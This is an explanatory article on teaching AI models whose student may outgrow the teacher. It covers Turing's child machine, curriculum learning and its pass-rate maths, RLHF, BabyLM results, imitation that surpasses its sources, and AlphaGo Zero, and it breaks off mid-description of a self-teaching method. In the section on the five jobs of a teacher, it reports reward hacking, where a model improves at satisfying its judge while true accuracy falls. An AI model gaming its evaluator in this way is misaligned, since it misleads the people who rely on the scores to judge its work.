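# Can teaching keep pace with superhuman AI? Curricula, mentors and oversight when the student outgrows the teacher

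## Teaching a machine instead of programming it

The developmental approach to artificial intelligence (AI) starts with a system that can do little and teaches it. The teacher, who may be a person or another AI model, chooses lessons for the model in training, shows it how things are done, corrects its mistakes and tries to pass on some sense of what matters. This resembles raising a child, except that an AI system may become better than all its teachers at what they teach, whereas a child seldom outgrows every adult around it.

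### Turing's child machine

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed teaching a machine in the article that introduced his imitation game, a test of whether a machine can pass for a person in written conversation. Turing (1950) estimated how long people would need to write a program for the game by hand. He guessed that playing the game well would take about a billion binary digits of storage. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish, if they threw nothing away. He wanted a faster method. Instead of a program that simulates the adult mind, he asked, "why not rather try to produce one which simulates the child's?" He thought an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. Programmers would supply a simple starting state, which he compared to a new notebook with little mechanism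 and many blank sheets. Teachers would do the rest, with about as much work as a human child requires.

Turing gave rewards and punishments a limited place in this education. He had used them to teach a small machine of his own a few things, but he thought the method too unorthodox to count as a success. If a teacher has no other channel, he argued, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Turing therefore wanted "unemotional" channels too, such as a symbolic language in which the teacher could give orders. The teacher would use rewards to train the machine to obey these orders, and would convey most of the content through the language.

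He also expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the pupil, though able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He described learning as "a search for a form of behaviour which will satisfy the teacher", though he allowed that some other criterion might replace the teacher. Behaviour that satisfies a teacher is only as good as the teacher's standards, and Turing's sketch relies heavily on them. In one version of the machine, which has logic built in, the established facts include the statement that everything the teacher says is true. Turing hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields, but he did not discuss who would teach them by then.

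### From child machines to language models

For decades researchers studied how machines learn but mostly neglected how to teach them. Developmental robotics, which took shape around the end of the twentieth century, was an exception. Its practitioners built robots that acquire skills such as hand-eye coordination, turn-taking and early language cumulatively, as infants do, by exploring and interacting with people. The early experiments lasted a few days at most, whereas an infant needs months or years to learn such skills.

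In machine learning proper, Leu and Tang (2019), in *On educating machine learners*, date the start of the field to 2009. In that year Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published a method of showing a neural network easy examples before hard ones, and called it curriculum learning (a curriculum is a choice of which tasks a student trains on and in what order). In 2015 the computer scientist Xiaojin Zhu gave teaching a general mathematical form. An ordinary learner receives a training set D and finds the model θ̂ that fits it best. Zhu's teacher works backwards from a target model θ* and looks for the training set that minimises

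‖θ̂ − θ*‖² + η|D|

that is, the distance between what the student learns and what it ought to learn, plus a price η for every example used. The formula makes an old assumption about teaching visible. The teacher already holds θ*, the complete right answer, and has only to get it across cheaply. A teacher whose student should end up better than the teacher has no θ* to aim at.

*A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (2015) took up Turing's idea of a child machine and proposed a system that would learn to communicate in an artificial environment through language and sparse rewards. The paper claims to differ from Turing because he expected people to program most of the child machine, which would take sixty programmers fifty years. That reading is doubtful, since Turing gave this estimate for programming the machine directly, the method he hoped to avoid.

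The language models that now dominate AI were developed differently. Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, grants that they can pass for people in conversation, but contrasts them with the machines Turing had in mind, which teachers would raise like children. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, see the difference as one of order, since a language model acquires broad capabilities before its developers work on its behaviour. A recent proposal called "model raising" would introduce values from the first step of training.

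### How a current model learns

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. A neural network processes a very large body of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI capabilities and risks, describes training runs that take weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model holds a great deal of knowledge but does not yet behave like an assistant. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) gives the example of a base model that, given the question "What is the capital of France?", continues with a question about Germany, because quiz questions tend to follow one another in its training text. People wrote that text and developers filter it, but hardly anyone wrote it to teach a model.

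Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, looks much more like teaching. In supervised fine-tuning, people or other models write good responses, and training raises the probability of each token in them, so the model learns from worked examples as a student would. Verma used this method to teach a model to use a search engine, training it on thousands of records of experts who searched, found the results thin, and searched again with a better query. On a real question, the model searched once, got mediocre results and answered anyway. It had learned the steps of searching without learning to judge when a second search was worthwhile.

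For qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as helpfulness, developers collect comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better. A second network, the reward model, then learns to give each answer a score r, such that the probability of people preferring answer A to answer B comes out as

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance and a two-point lead 88%. The main model is then trained to produce high-scoring answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Comparing answers takes less skill than writing them, but a comparison doesn't record how much better one answer is. Suppose one action always yields 1, and another has a 40% chance of yielding 10 and otherwise yields nothing. A judge who compares single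 outcomes will prefer the first action 60% of the time, although the second yields 4 on average.

When a program can check the answer, developers don't need a judge of taste. Such a program, called a verifier, might run unit tests on code or compare an answer with a known result in mathematics. The model makes several attempts at a problem, the verifier scores them, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. This is Turing's reward and punishment, and his arithmetic still applies. A pass-or-fail mark carries at most one bit per attempt, and none when every attempt fails. Verma ran into this problem. The search agent's first queries were malformed, every attempt failed the format check in the same way, and nothing improved until a few hundred demonstrations enabled some attempts to pass. This is why developers usually start with demonstrations and add rewards later.

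The reward stage's contribution is less clear. In Verma's measurements, first-attempt accuracy rose by about two points, while the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 tries fell by about three. The reward stage seems to have made the model use its existing knowledge more reliably, which is called elicitation, rather than given it new knowledge. The runs used only one or a few graphics processors, so they do not settle what happens at the scale of the large laboratories.

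In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every stage in the making of one family of models, which allows a rough comparison of the stages. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Next came 100 billion tokens of mathematics, code and general knowledge, with instructions and worked reasoning mixed in to prepare for the later stages, and then a shorter stage of training on long documents. For the version with 32 billion parameters, all this took about 47 days. Supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences (directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model) and reinforcement learning took about nine more, including repeated runs with different settings. About a sixth of the total time therefore went to stages that resemble teaching. Time is a poor measure of influence, though, since those nine days turn a text predictor into something that reasons step by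 step and answers questions.

Developers use "teacher" and "student" mostly for distillation, in which a student model trains on the outputs of a more powerful teacher model. Distillation is inexpensive and works well, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that it needs a teacher that already exists, so it cannot directly advance the most capable models. Teaching is harder when the student is more capable than the teacher.

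### The five jobs of a teacher

Turing's teacher gives orders, facts and rewards, and today's training pipeline divides similar duties among data curators, annotators, reward models and verifiers. The work consists of five jobs: setting tasks, advising, labelling answers, judging results and passing on values. These jobs make quite different demands on the teacher's ability, so a person who is fit for one can be useless for another.

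Setting tasks is the part of teaching that requires the least skill at the tasks themselves. An athletics coach can set a sprinter a target that the coach could never run. But the coach needs a sense of what is difficult for that particular sprinter, which can be hard to get. Bengio and colleagues could rank geometric shapes by how much they varied, but as Leu and Tang explain, for much material the teacher has no readily computable measure of difficulty. Self-paced learning, a later method, infers difficulty from the student's own progress, so the student takes over part of the teacher's job.

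An adviser, or mentor, is a teacher whom the student can consult while acting. Little in the pipeline above corresponds to this job, although parents and driving instructors do something close to it. The mentor has to know a better move than the student would have made in whatever situation the student reaches, and a strong student will reach situations the mentor has never seen. But the advice can be narrow. A mentor who knows only which actions do irreparable damage can still help a student who is better at everything else.

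Labelling means supplying the answers a student trains on, whether one-word categories or full demonstrations, so it seems to require a teacher who can do the task. Verma describes a ceiling on this method, since a model that imitates a demonstrator can at best become as good as the demonstrator. This is true almost by definition for a student that copies perfectly, mistakes included. But a pretrained student already has knowledge of its own, and it may learn the correct pattern in a set of labels more readily than the scattered errors. Experiments are needed to determine whether the ceiling holds for such a student.

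A teacher who judges results only has to recognise a good one, which is often easier than producing it, just as checking a completed crossword is easier than solving it. A student that trains on these judgements can therefore surpass its teacher, up to the limit of what the teacher can recognise. Past that limit, the student may get better only at satisfying the judge, which researchers call reward hacking. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stood at 0.50 while the rate of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Reward hacking can also happen when the judge is a program, because a program can't be flattered but may check the wrong thing.

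Passing on values seems to need no technical ability, since parents with no medical training raise surgeons. Checking whether the values have taken hold is harder, because a teacher in Turing's position sees behaviour and very little of what produces it. Writing the values down as formal rules only moves the problem to deciding how the rules apply. Drechsler and Plump built a small program that ranks actions by the principles they violate, with protection of life at priority 100 and truthfulness at 50. When an attacker asks where someone is, the program prefers a lie, but it has to be told that the truth would endanger a life. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that a wrong classification can yield a decision that is formally correct and still inappropriate. If the student acts in a field that its teacher does not understand, the teacher of values also needs the ability to judge actions in that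 field.

### What "superhuman" means

A system is superhuman at a task when it does the task better than the best people. The same system can be superhuman at one task and poor at another. Chess, which Turing mentioned as a possible first subject for his machine, is a familiar example, since no human player can now match the best programs.

Results in other fields are mixed. In 2025 two systems, Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental model from OpenAI, solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at the level of a human gold medallist, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This puts them above most people who teach mathematics, but the Olympiad is a contest for secondary-school students, so the result does not show that they are better than the best mathematicians. In February 2026 heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* summarised the same experts' view that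 general-purpose models which excel in complex settings could still fail at counting objects or reasoning about physical space. Almost any adult could check a model's answers on those tasks. These limits are shifting quickly, with capability on some measures doubling within months.

A teacher can thus be better than the student at one task and worse at another at the same time. Even within a single task, the teacher may be able to do some jobs and not others, since someone who could never have found a proof may still be able to set the problem or follow the solution. So we have to ask separately, for each of the five jobs, whether a teacher can still do it once the student is better at the task.

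## How a curriculum works and when it stops teaching

A curriculum matters most in reinforcement learning when each attempt is marked right or wrong. The student learns only from the difference between its right and wrong attempts at a task, so it learns nothing from tasks it always solves or always fails.

### Why a mastered task teaches nothing

Let p be the student's pass rate on a task, the share of its attempts that succeed. Training shifts the model's parameters in the direction that raises p fastest, which mathematicians call the gradient and write ∇p. Let S be the average, over successful attempts, of the shift that would make the attempt more likely, and let F be the same average over failed attempts. Only successes count towards p, so ∇p = pS. The probabilities of all possible attempts add up to one, so no shift can make every attempt more likely at once, and the averages cancel: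 pS + (1 − p)F = 0. Combining the two equations gives

∇p = p(1 − p)(S − F)

The difference S − F determines what the student learns, since it separates what the student does when it succeeds from what it does when it fails. The factor p(1 − p) determines how strongly the student learns it. This factor peaks at 0.25 when the student succeeds half the time and falls to zero when the student always fails or always succeeds. At a pass rate of 95% it is about a fifth of its peak, and at 99% about a twenty-fifth.

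Developers cannot observe p directly, so they work with a handful of attempts. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, the model attempts each problem several times, and training compares each attempt's mark with the group's average. Suppose a success is marked 1 and a failure 0, and six of eight attempts succeed. The average is 0.75, so each success counts as +0.25 and each failure as −0.75, and training makes the successes more likely and the failures less likely. (The usual version also rescales these differences.) If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

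A group of eight therefore teaches something only if it contains both outcomes, which happens with probability

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

| Pass rate p | Strength p(1 − p) | Chance that eight attempts include both outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 99% |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 90% |
| 0.95 | 0.048 | 34% |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 8% |

A hard task with a pass rate of 5% has the same 34% chance of producing a mixed group as an easy one with a pass rate of 95%. Suppose a teacher writes a thousand problems, each of which the student solves half the time. One training round of 8,000 attempts, eight per problem, yields about 992 of these useful mixed groups. Once the student solves every problem 99% of the time, the same number of attempts yields about 77. Using 32 attempts per problem raises the chance of a mixed group at 99% to 27.5%, but the round then takes four times as many attempts.

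A fixed syllabus thus stops teaching a model once the model has mastered it. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with most existing training methods, a model learns nothing from questions it always fails or always solves. The paper's method prioritizes questions on which the model's success varies most. In experiments with several models and sets of reasoning problems, this raised final accuracy and in some cases reached it in a third of the usual training steps.

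### When difficulty ratings go stale

A teacher could try to get round the problem by arranging a large stock of tasks from easy to hard, so that the student always has something harder ahead. This requires knowing in advance how hard each task will be when the student gets to it. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, tested how accurate such forecasts are. They trained a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a collection of school-level arithmetic word problems that includes 7,473 for training. They paused training repeatedly to test the model on the same 1,495 problems, with 32 attempts at each.

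The order of difficulty stayed fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.81 between the start and the end, where 1 would mean an identical order. But the teacher can't tell from a ranking which problems are useful at a given point in training. Of the 270 problems that began in the medium range, with pass rates between 37.5% and 62.5%, only 56 were still there at the end. Another 104 had moved in, for a total of 160, so the supply of medium problems shrank by about 40% in a single pass through the training set. Some of this movement is measurement error, because a pass rate near one half, estimated from 32 attempts, is uncertain by about nine percentage points either way. But measurement error can't explain the rise in the average pass rate from 66% to 80%.

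Li and colleagues then compared several ways of choosing problems. One curriculum followed a fixed order from easy to hard, based on the untrained model's pass rates. Another re-measured difficulty throughout training and always used problems of medium difficulty for the model at that point. A staged curriculum also re-measured difficulty, but moved to a harder range whenever progress on a separate set of problems levelled off. The model scored 61.4% on the test set before training. The figures below are averages over three runs.

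| Curriculum | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| No curriculum | 64.4% |
| Always medium difficulty | 64.5% |
| Fixed order, easy to hard | 65.2% |
| Staged, up to moderately hard problems | 65.9% |
| Staged, then harder still | 64.1% |

Staying at medium difficulty, where p(1 − p) is largest, gained almost nothing over having no curriculum. The formula explains part of this. The model solves moderately hard problems in two to four of eight attempts, and at the middle of that range p(1 − p) is only 6% below its peak. Moving to harder problems therefore weakens the training signal only slightly, and the model may learn more from them. The formula measures the strength of the signal from a task, but not whether training on that task improves performance on anything else.

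The decline in the hardest range is more puzzling. Training there used only problems that the model solved one to three times out of eight, so every group contained both right and wrong answers, and none was wasted in the way described above. The paper's detailed records show that in two of the three runs, accuracy on the monitoring problems also fell steeply when training continued in the moderately hard range, in one case from 64% to 55% within a hundred updates. The runs may therefore have become unstable at about that point regardless of which problems came next.

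These differences are small. The GSM8K test has 1,319 questions, so the 1.4-point gap between the staged curriculum and the medium one is about 19 questions. In two of the three runs, the staged curriculum beat the fixed order by five questions or fewer. It did better in every run, though, and the comparison slightly favoured the other methods, because Li and colleagues reported the best test score for each of those but chose the staged model without looking at the test. Still, they tested only one small model on one set of problems, and the staged method changed several things at once, including the pool of training problems.

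The fixed order did well even though its ratings went stale, so the harm from stale ratings shouldn't be overstated. Late in training, it assigned a batch of problems that the untrained model had solved 40% of the time and the model now solved 56% of the time. But p(1 − p) is nearly the same at 40% and 56%, so the outdated rating did almost no harm. Stale ratings do real harm when they lead to the student being given problems it has already mastered, and that risk grows the more the student has improved since the teacher made the list.

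A curriculum can also work without difficulty ratings from the teacher, who only has to supply the tasks. Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* that tasks may be hard in several ways and have no natural order. Their program chose the next task as if choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The reward was the student's progress, measured for instance by how much its prediction error on an example fell after training on it, divided by the time the example took. The program more often chose kinds of task that were producing good progress, but occasionally tried the others because a task that is hopeless early on may be useful later. In some cases this halved the training time.

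### Does a child's order suit a machine?

The most familiar human curriculum leads a child from simple speech to complicated books. The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, lets researchers try it on language models. Entrants train models on at most 100 million words, roughly the amount of language a person hears while growing up, or on at most 10 million in a smaller division. The standard training texts include speech to children, children's stories and encyclopedia articles in simple English.

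Many entrants in the BabyLM Challenge have tried to put their training text in a sensible order. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) lists the usual ways to sort it, which are by sentence length, by the complexity of sentences or documents, by variety of vocabulary, and by the difficulty of the source, such as speech to children before encyclopedia articles. The results have been disappointing. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that curriculum learning was again the most popular approach, but the best results again came from changes to the models' design or to what they were trained to predict. Winners included a model that learns by restoring hidden words and one that divides its work among specialised parts.

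Competition entries differ in many ways at once, so their results are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment would give, but two results suggest that some kinds of ordering help. In the 100-million-word division, no entry had a better overall average than the organisers' strongest baseline model, which they had trained on short passages first and longer ones later. One of the winners in the 10-million-word division kept changing which words it hid from the model, concentrating on those the model was currently worst at predicting, so the measure of difficulty came from the student itself.

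*The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) describes a cleaner test of passage length. In one leading entry, developers limited passages to 32, then 64, then 128 tokens before training the model on the full texts. The model averaged 61.0 on language-understanding tasks, compared with 59.7 for an otherwise similar model trained without the schedule. The gain is modest, and the schedule draws little on how children learn.

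*Do Syntactic Categories Help in Developmentally Motivated Curriculum Learning for Language Models?* examines a large archive of conversations with children and finds no strong differences in grammar between the age groups, so sorting the archive by the child's age does little to sort it by grammatical difficulty. Some of the curricula in the study helped with tasks about human reading, but most of the improvement came from the selection of texts rather than their order. Selection also mattered more than childlikeness in the competition's fourth edition, held in 2026, which added a division for models that learn several languages. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Qwenfant*, describe the entry that was leading this division when they submitted it. They had a language model summarise and translate the training texts, used a larger network, and let it read character by character. Together these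 changes raised the score by 11 points. They also cite reports from earlier entrants that some of the child-oriented material lowers scores on standard tests.

### Order in large-scale pretraining

These models are tiny, so order could matter more or less at larger scale. One reason to expect it to matter less is that in pretraining the model receives the correct next token after every prediction, so even a text that is far too hard provides a correction at each step. Pass-or-fail marks, by contrast, provide no information when tasks are far too hard. A bad order in pretraining can therefore waste some effort without stopping learning.

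Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*, trained more than 200 models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens. They rated texts by six measures of difficulty, such as length, variety of vocabulary and how far a text can be compressed. In their simplest test, a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens strictly from easy to hard. For most measures, it was ahead of a model trained in random order until about 4 billion tokens. Its lead then shrank, and by the end the two were level or nearly so. Across all the experiments, the better curricula reached the random model's level in 18% to 45% fewer steps. Training in order first and then in random order gave lasting gains of up to 3.5%.

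Two of the measures gave odd results. With perplexity, which scores how surprising a text is to an existing language model, the model started strongly and then declined, probably because many of the most surprising texts are garbled. With a readability formula, the model at first did worse than one trained in random order and caught up only later, though a schedule that used the same formula but gave more of the training to harder texts ended 1.6% ahead. Zhang and colleagues compared many combinations of measure and schedule but trained only one model for each, so some may have come out ahead by luck.

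Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, came closest to a long test of teaching models in the order children learn. They trained models of 14 million to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens, sorted by the age at which people typically learn the words, by word frequency, or by the variety of verbs. They also trained 1-billion-parameter models, but only with the verb ordering and in random order. Models went through the same phases of learning whatever the order. The curricula made training steadier in the smallest models, but the difference had narrowed by 410 million parameters. Reversing the verb ordering in a small model removed much of its advantage in accuracy, so the direction of the ordering did matter.

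This experiment shows how poorly a human measure of difficulty can fit a machine. Elgaar and Amiri checked how well each measure predicted trained models' errors. The age at which people learn words had the weakest correlation, at 0.62, against 0.73 for word frequency and 0.76 for verb variety. The texts ranked easiest tended to consist of computer code, structured data and specialised vocabulary, while those ranked hardest could include repetitive lists of words. Code can rank as easy because it has few late-learned words. Sorting by difficulty therefore also changed which sources the model saw at each stage, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of difficulty from that of subject matter.

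A test on a larger model gave a mixed result. *ZGCM-1* (2026) compares two training runs of a model with 7 billion parameters, each on 10 billion tokens. In one run, the developers sorted ordinary prose from simple to complex vocabulary and mixed in code and mathematics in random order. They measured both runs in bits per byte, the average amount of information the model still lacks about each byte of text, so lower is better. The sorted run reached 0.81 on code, compared with 1.99 for the random run, and 0.94 on mathematics, compared with 0.97. It did slightly worse, by 0.03 to 0.09, on three tests of general knowledge and common sense. The improvement thus appeared in code and mathematics, which the developers had not sorted. The result is weak evidence for any particular order, because the developers also removed texts with extreme scores from the sorted run, and the gap on code is so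 wide that something may have been wrong with the random run.

### Why one order cannot suit every student

*A Mathematical Theory of Understanding* (Taşkesen, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to distrust a universal syllabus. It models a learner, either a person or a neural network, as a set of concepts, a few of which the learner has from the start, and rules for which concepts make others learnable. In this model, a lesson on a concept works only if the learner already has the prerequisites; otherwise it is noise, however clearly the teacher explains it.

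Her main example has two learners who start with counting and need to reach multiplication. One learns addition from counting, then understands rows and columns of objects as repeated addition, and combines the two into multiplication. The other is a visual learner, who needs to understand rows and columns before learning addition. If a teacher gives both of them lessons on addition, rows and columns, and multiplication, in that order, the first learner masters everything. The visual learner can't follow the addition lesson, understands the one on rows and columns, and then can't learn multiplication because addition is still missing. Four lessons would serve both learners, with addition taught before and again after rows and columns, but each learner alone needs only three.

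Taşkesen proves that a common course can be slower than individual teaching by a factor proportional to the number of types of learner. She also shows that if a target lies several prerequisites away, any course shorter than that distance fails completely, and one more lesson at the right point can turn failure into success. A model whose attempts at a problem all fail is in a similar position.

The theorem concerns an idealised learner for whom each lesson either works fully or does nothing. A language model, by contrast, can learn something from a text it mostly cannot predict, and Taşkesen doesn't measure the prerequisites of any real network. The theorem does show that two learners can start with the same knowledge, be able to learn the same things, and still need their lessons in different orders. A syllabus that has worked for generations of children is therefore no guide to teaching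 a network until somebody has tested it on that network. Even then, it would be a poor guide to teaching a second network that learned differently.

### What people and machines have in common as students

In the early 1930s the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued that testing what children can do alone misses what matters most for teaching, which is what they can do with help. He called the gap between the two the zone of proximal development and thought good teaching takes place inside it.

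This zone differs from the middle range of pass rates in one way that matters when the student is very capable. A pass rate records attempts without help, whereas Vygotsky's zone depends on a helper, whom he described as an adult or a more capable peer. A problem with a pass rate of zero can still lie inside the zone if a demonstration leads to a first success, as happened with Verma's search agent. One of the award-winning papers that Charpentier and colleagues describe borrows Vygotsky's term for similar work, in which a teacher model helped very small language models hold more grammatical and coherent conversations. A teacher whom the student has outgrown can still choose problems that the student sometimes solves, but may lack the knowledge to help with the ones the student never solves.

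Guidance that helps beginners can also hinder more experienced learners, as shown by experiments reviewed in *The Expertise Reversal Effect* (Kalyuga et al., 2003). Beginners generally learn more from studying worked solutions than from solving the same problems. This advantage shrinks as they gain experience, and eventually they learn more from solving problems. In a related finding, trainees who were new to electrical circuits learned best from diagrams with explanations written into them, but after further training they did better with the diagrams alone. The paper explains the reversal by the limits of working memory. Experienced learners already have a mental scheme for the problem, and they spend effort reconciling it with explanations they don't need.

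Language models don't have a working memory of the human kind, so this explanation doesn't carry over, and the human experiments can't tell a developer when demonstrations will start to get in a model's way. What does carry over is the dependence on the learner's current state. A worked solution can be the right lesson in one month and the wrong one in the next, for a trainee electrician as for a network, although the reasons differ. In both cases the teacher has to keep measuring, and a teacher who goes by the student's age or by the lesson number will sooner or later get it wrong. The order of a school syllabus has a much weaker claim. It reflects what children find hard and which ideas they need first, and on the evidence from pretraining a model's difficulties match those of people only loosely. (These experiments tested knowledge and skill, and the order in which a model meets values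 is a separate matter.)

If a verifier marks the answers, even a simple program can match difficulty to the student. It counts the successes in each group of eight attempts and discards problems that have become too easy. Neither the program nor its operator has to be able to solve any of them. New problems are the scarce resource. GSM8K had only 7,473 training problems, and Foster and colleagues observe that people already put much effort into writing questions hard enough for the latest models. A student that keeps improving needs a steady supply of problems it can solve about half the time or a little less, so some developers now have models write them.

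## Learning tasks that the teacher cannot do

A student that only copies its teachers usually ends up no better than the best of them. It can do somewhat better by averaging over many teachers whose mistakes differ. It can do much better if it tries things for itself and has a reliable way to tell which attempts succeeded.

### When copying beats the people copied

Suppose a model learns chess from the games of k players. Training it to predict the next move pushes its predictions towards the average of the players' habits, so if a third of them would take a pawn in some position, the model gives that move a probability of one third. If player i chooses move y in position x with probability f_i(y | x), an ideal imitator learns

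f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σ f_i(y | x)

A model that picks moves at random with these probabilities is in effect choosing a random player to copy before every move. Its expected score is the average of the players' scores, which can't exceed the best player's score. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) proves this for an idealised imitator with unlimited data.

But developers can set the model's temperature, which controls how readily it departs from its most probable move. At a temperature of 1 it follows the probabilities it has learned, and near 0 it almost always takes the most probable move. Suppose each player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among six bad ones, so that each bad move gets 10%. The model then finds the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, and almost always near 0. Lowering the temperature works like a vote among the players, and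 it can even improve on a single player whose mistakes are random.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a database of about a billion games from the online chess server Lichess. They trained networks with 50 million parameters to continue written records of games, without showing them the board or telling them the rules. One was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against a chess program to establish its rating. With the temperature close to zero, the first two networks reached about 1500, well above any player they had learned from. The third did not surpass the players it had learned from.

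Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, which fits the idea that the vote filters out occasional blunders. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way. The moves in their data varied less as they included stronger players, but they could measure this only in positions that occur often, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

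A vote removes mistakes that differ from player to player but reinforces the ones they share. If the players in the example all chose the same bad move 60% of the time, a low temperature would reduce the imitator's success from 40% to zero. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested both cases with invented facts about fictional people and places, which could not have been in any model's earlier training data. When each of 100 simulated experts knew only 20% of the facts and gave random wrong answers about the rest, a model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly.

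Real people often share misconceptions, so Abreu and colleagues also simulated specialists who write mostly about what they know. If lawyers write most of the text about law, a model that copies the usual answer to a legal question is mainly copying lawyers. With enough specialists, the model reached high accuracy even though each specialist knew at most a tenth of the facts. A model may also combine what different experts know. One expert might know which town a person was born in, and another which country the town is in. The model could then name the person's country of birth, which neither expert knew, using only facts the experts supplied.

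Zhang and colleagues caution that their chess result, which comes from removing errors, is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not devise. Training on games by players rated 1000 can produce a model rated 1500, but something else must explain how a program came to beat the world's best players.

### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, began with a network trained to predict the moves of human experts. DeepMind then improved this network with reinforcement learning and trained another to predict who would win from a given position. During a game, a search program used both networks to look ahead. This combination beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

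In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues then removed the human games from training. AlphaGo Zero starts with a single network whose settings are random. Given a position, the network outputs a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the current player's prospects. Before each move, a search program uses the network to explore 1,600 continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. The search favours moves that have led to good positions so far, with a bonus for moves that have a high p but that it has seldom tried. The moves it visits most are usually much stronger than the network's own first choices. AlphaGo Zero picks its move from these, plays both sides to the end, and scores the game by the rules. The result z is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.

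The network then trains on the finished games by minimising

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where π is the share of the search's preference that each move received, and the sum runs over all moves. (A further term keeps the network's parameters small.) The left-hand part pulls the network's estimate towards the actual result, and the right-hand part pulls its move probabilities towards the search's choices. A better network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

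Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe the program as "its own teacher". The teacher is the same network as the student, but with search added. Although the two have the same knowledge, at every stage search could produce better moves than the network would choose alone, and the network learned from those moves. The final network had a rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

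The rules of Go supply what a human teacher would otherwise have to provide. They specify which moves are legal and what position each one leads to, so the program can search ahead without human help. They also determine the winner, even when the play is beyond human understanding. A program that overrates some kind of position will lose games from it and have to correct its estimate. In self-play, the opponent improves exactly as fast as the program, so the program keeps winning about half the time, which is when pass-or-fail marks are most informative.

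After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. Master had learned partly from human games and had won 60 out of 60 online games against top professionals.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design only to predict the moves of strong human players. This network played better at first, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day, even though the network remained better at predicting professionals' moves. Human beginners learn about "ladders", a type of capturing sequence, in their first lessons, but the self-taught program understood them only late in training.

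### Puzzles from a program

Most subjects have no built-in opponent, so a language model needs another source of problems at the right level. For some puzzles, a short program can write the problems and check the answers. In the number game Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A program can set an easy puzzle with four numbers up to 10 or a hard one with six numbers up to 100, and check any answer with simple arithmetic.

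In *Frontier Learning*, Faro, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) use such generators during training. Nobody knows in advance which settings will suit the model, because the size of the numbers, how many there are and which operations are allowed all interact. Their method scores each problem by the model's attempts. A problem that the model never solves scores zero, and any other problem scores the share of attempts that failed. One success in eight attempts scores 0.875, while eight successes score zero, so the method favours problems that the model can only just solve. It keeps a store of promising settings, changes them slightly to find new ones, and occasionally tries settings at random.

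Faro and colleagues report that their method outperformed methods with a fixed stock of problems on five kinds of puzzle and with three families of models. The gap was widest in long training runs. On a task called DICE, their method reached 71.8 after the others had levelled off at 33.3. Like the rules of Go, these generators let the student keep improving after it surpasses the person who wrote them. But someone has to write the generator, which is feasible for number puzzles and much less so for, say, the proofs a mathematician would care about.

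### A model that writes its own practice problems

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, tried to do without such a generator and asked whether a model could write useful practice for problems it could not solve. A student who can't yet solve a hard calculus problem may still be able to make up easy exercises on the rule it depends on.

They took a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and let it attempt competition mathematics problems from three collections 128 times each. They kept only the problems it never solved, used half of these for training, and reserved the other half for the final test. Their method, called SOAR, starts with two copies of the model, a teacher and a student, and runs as follows:

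1. The teacher writes sets of 64 practice problems with answers. Nobody checks either, and the teacher never sees the hard problems.
2. For each set, a student trains on the practice problems for ten short steps.
3. The student then attempts a sample of the hard training problems, whose correct answers the developers know. The teacher's reward for the set is the rise in the student's accuracy, averaged over several students because single runs are noisy.
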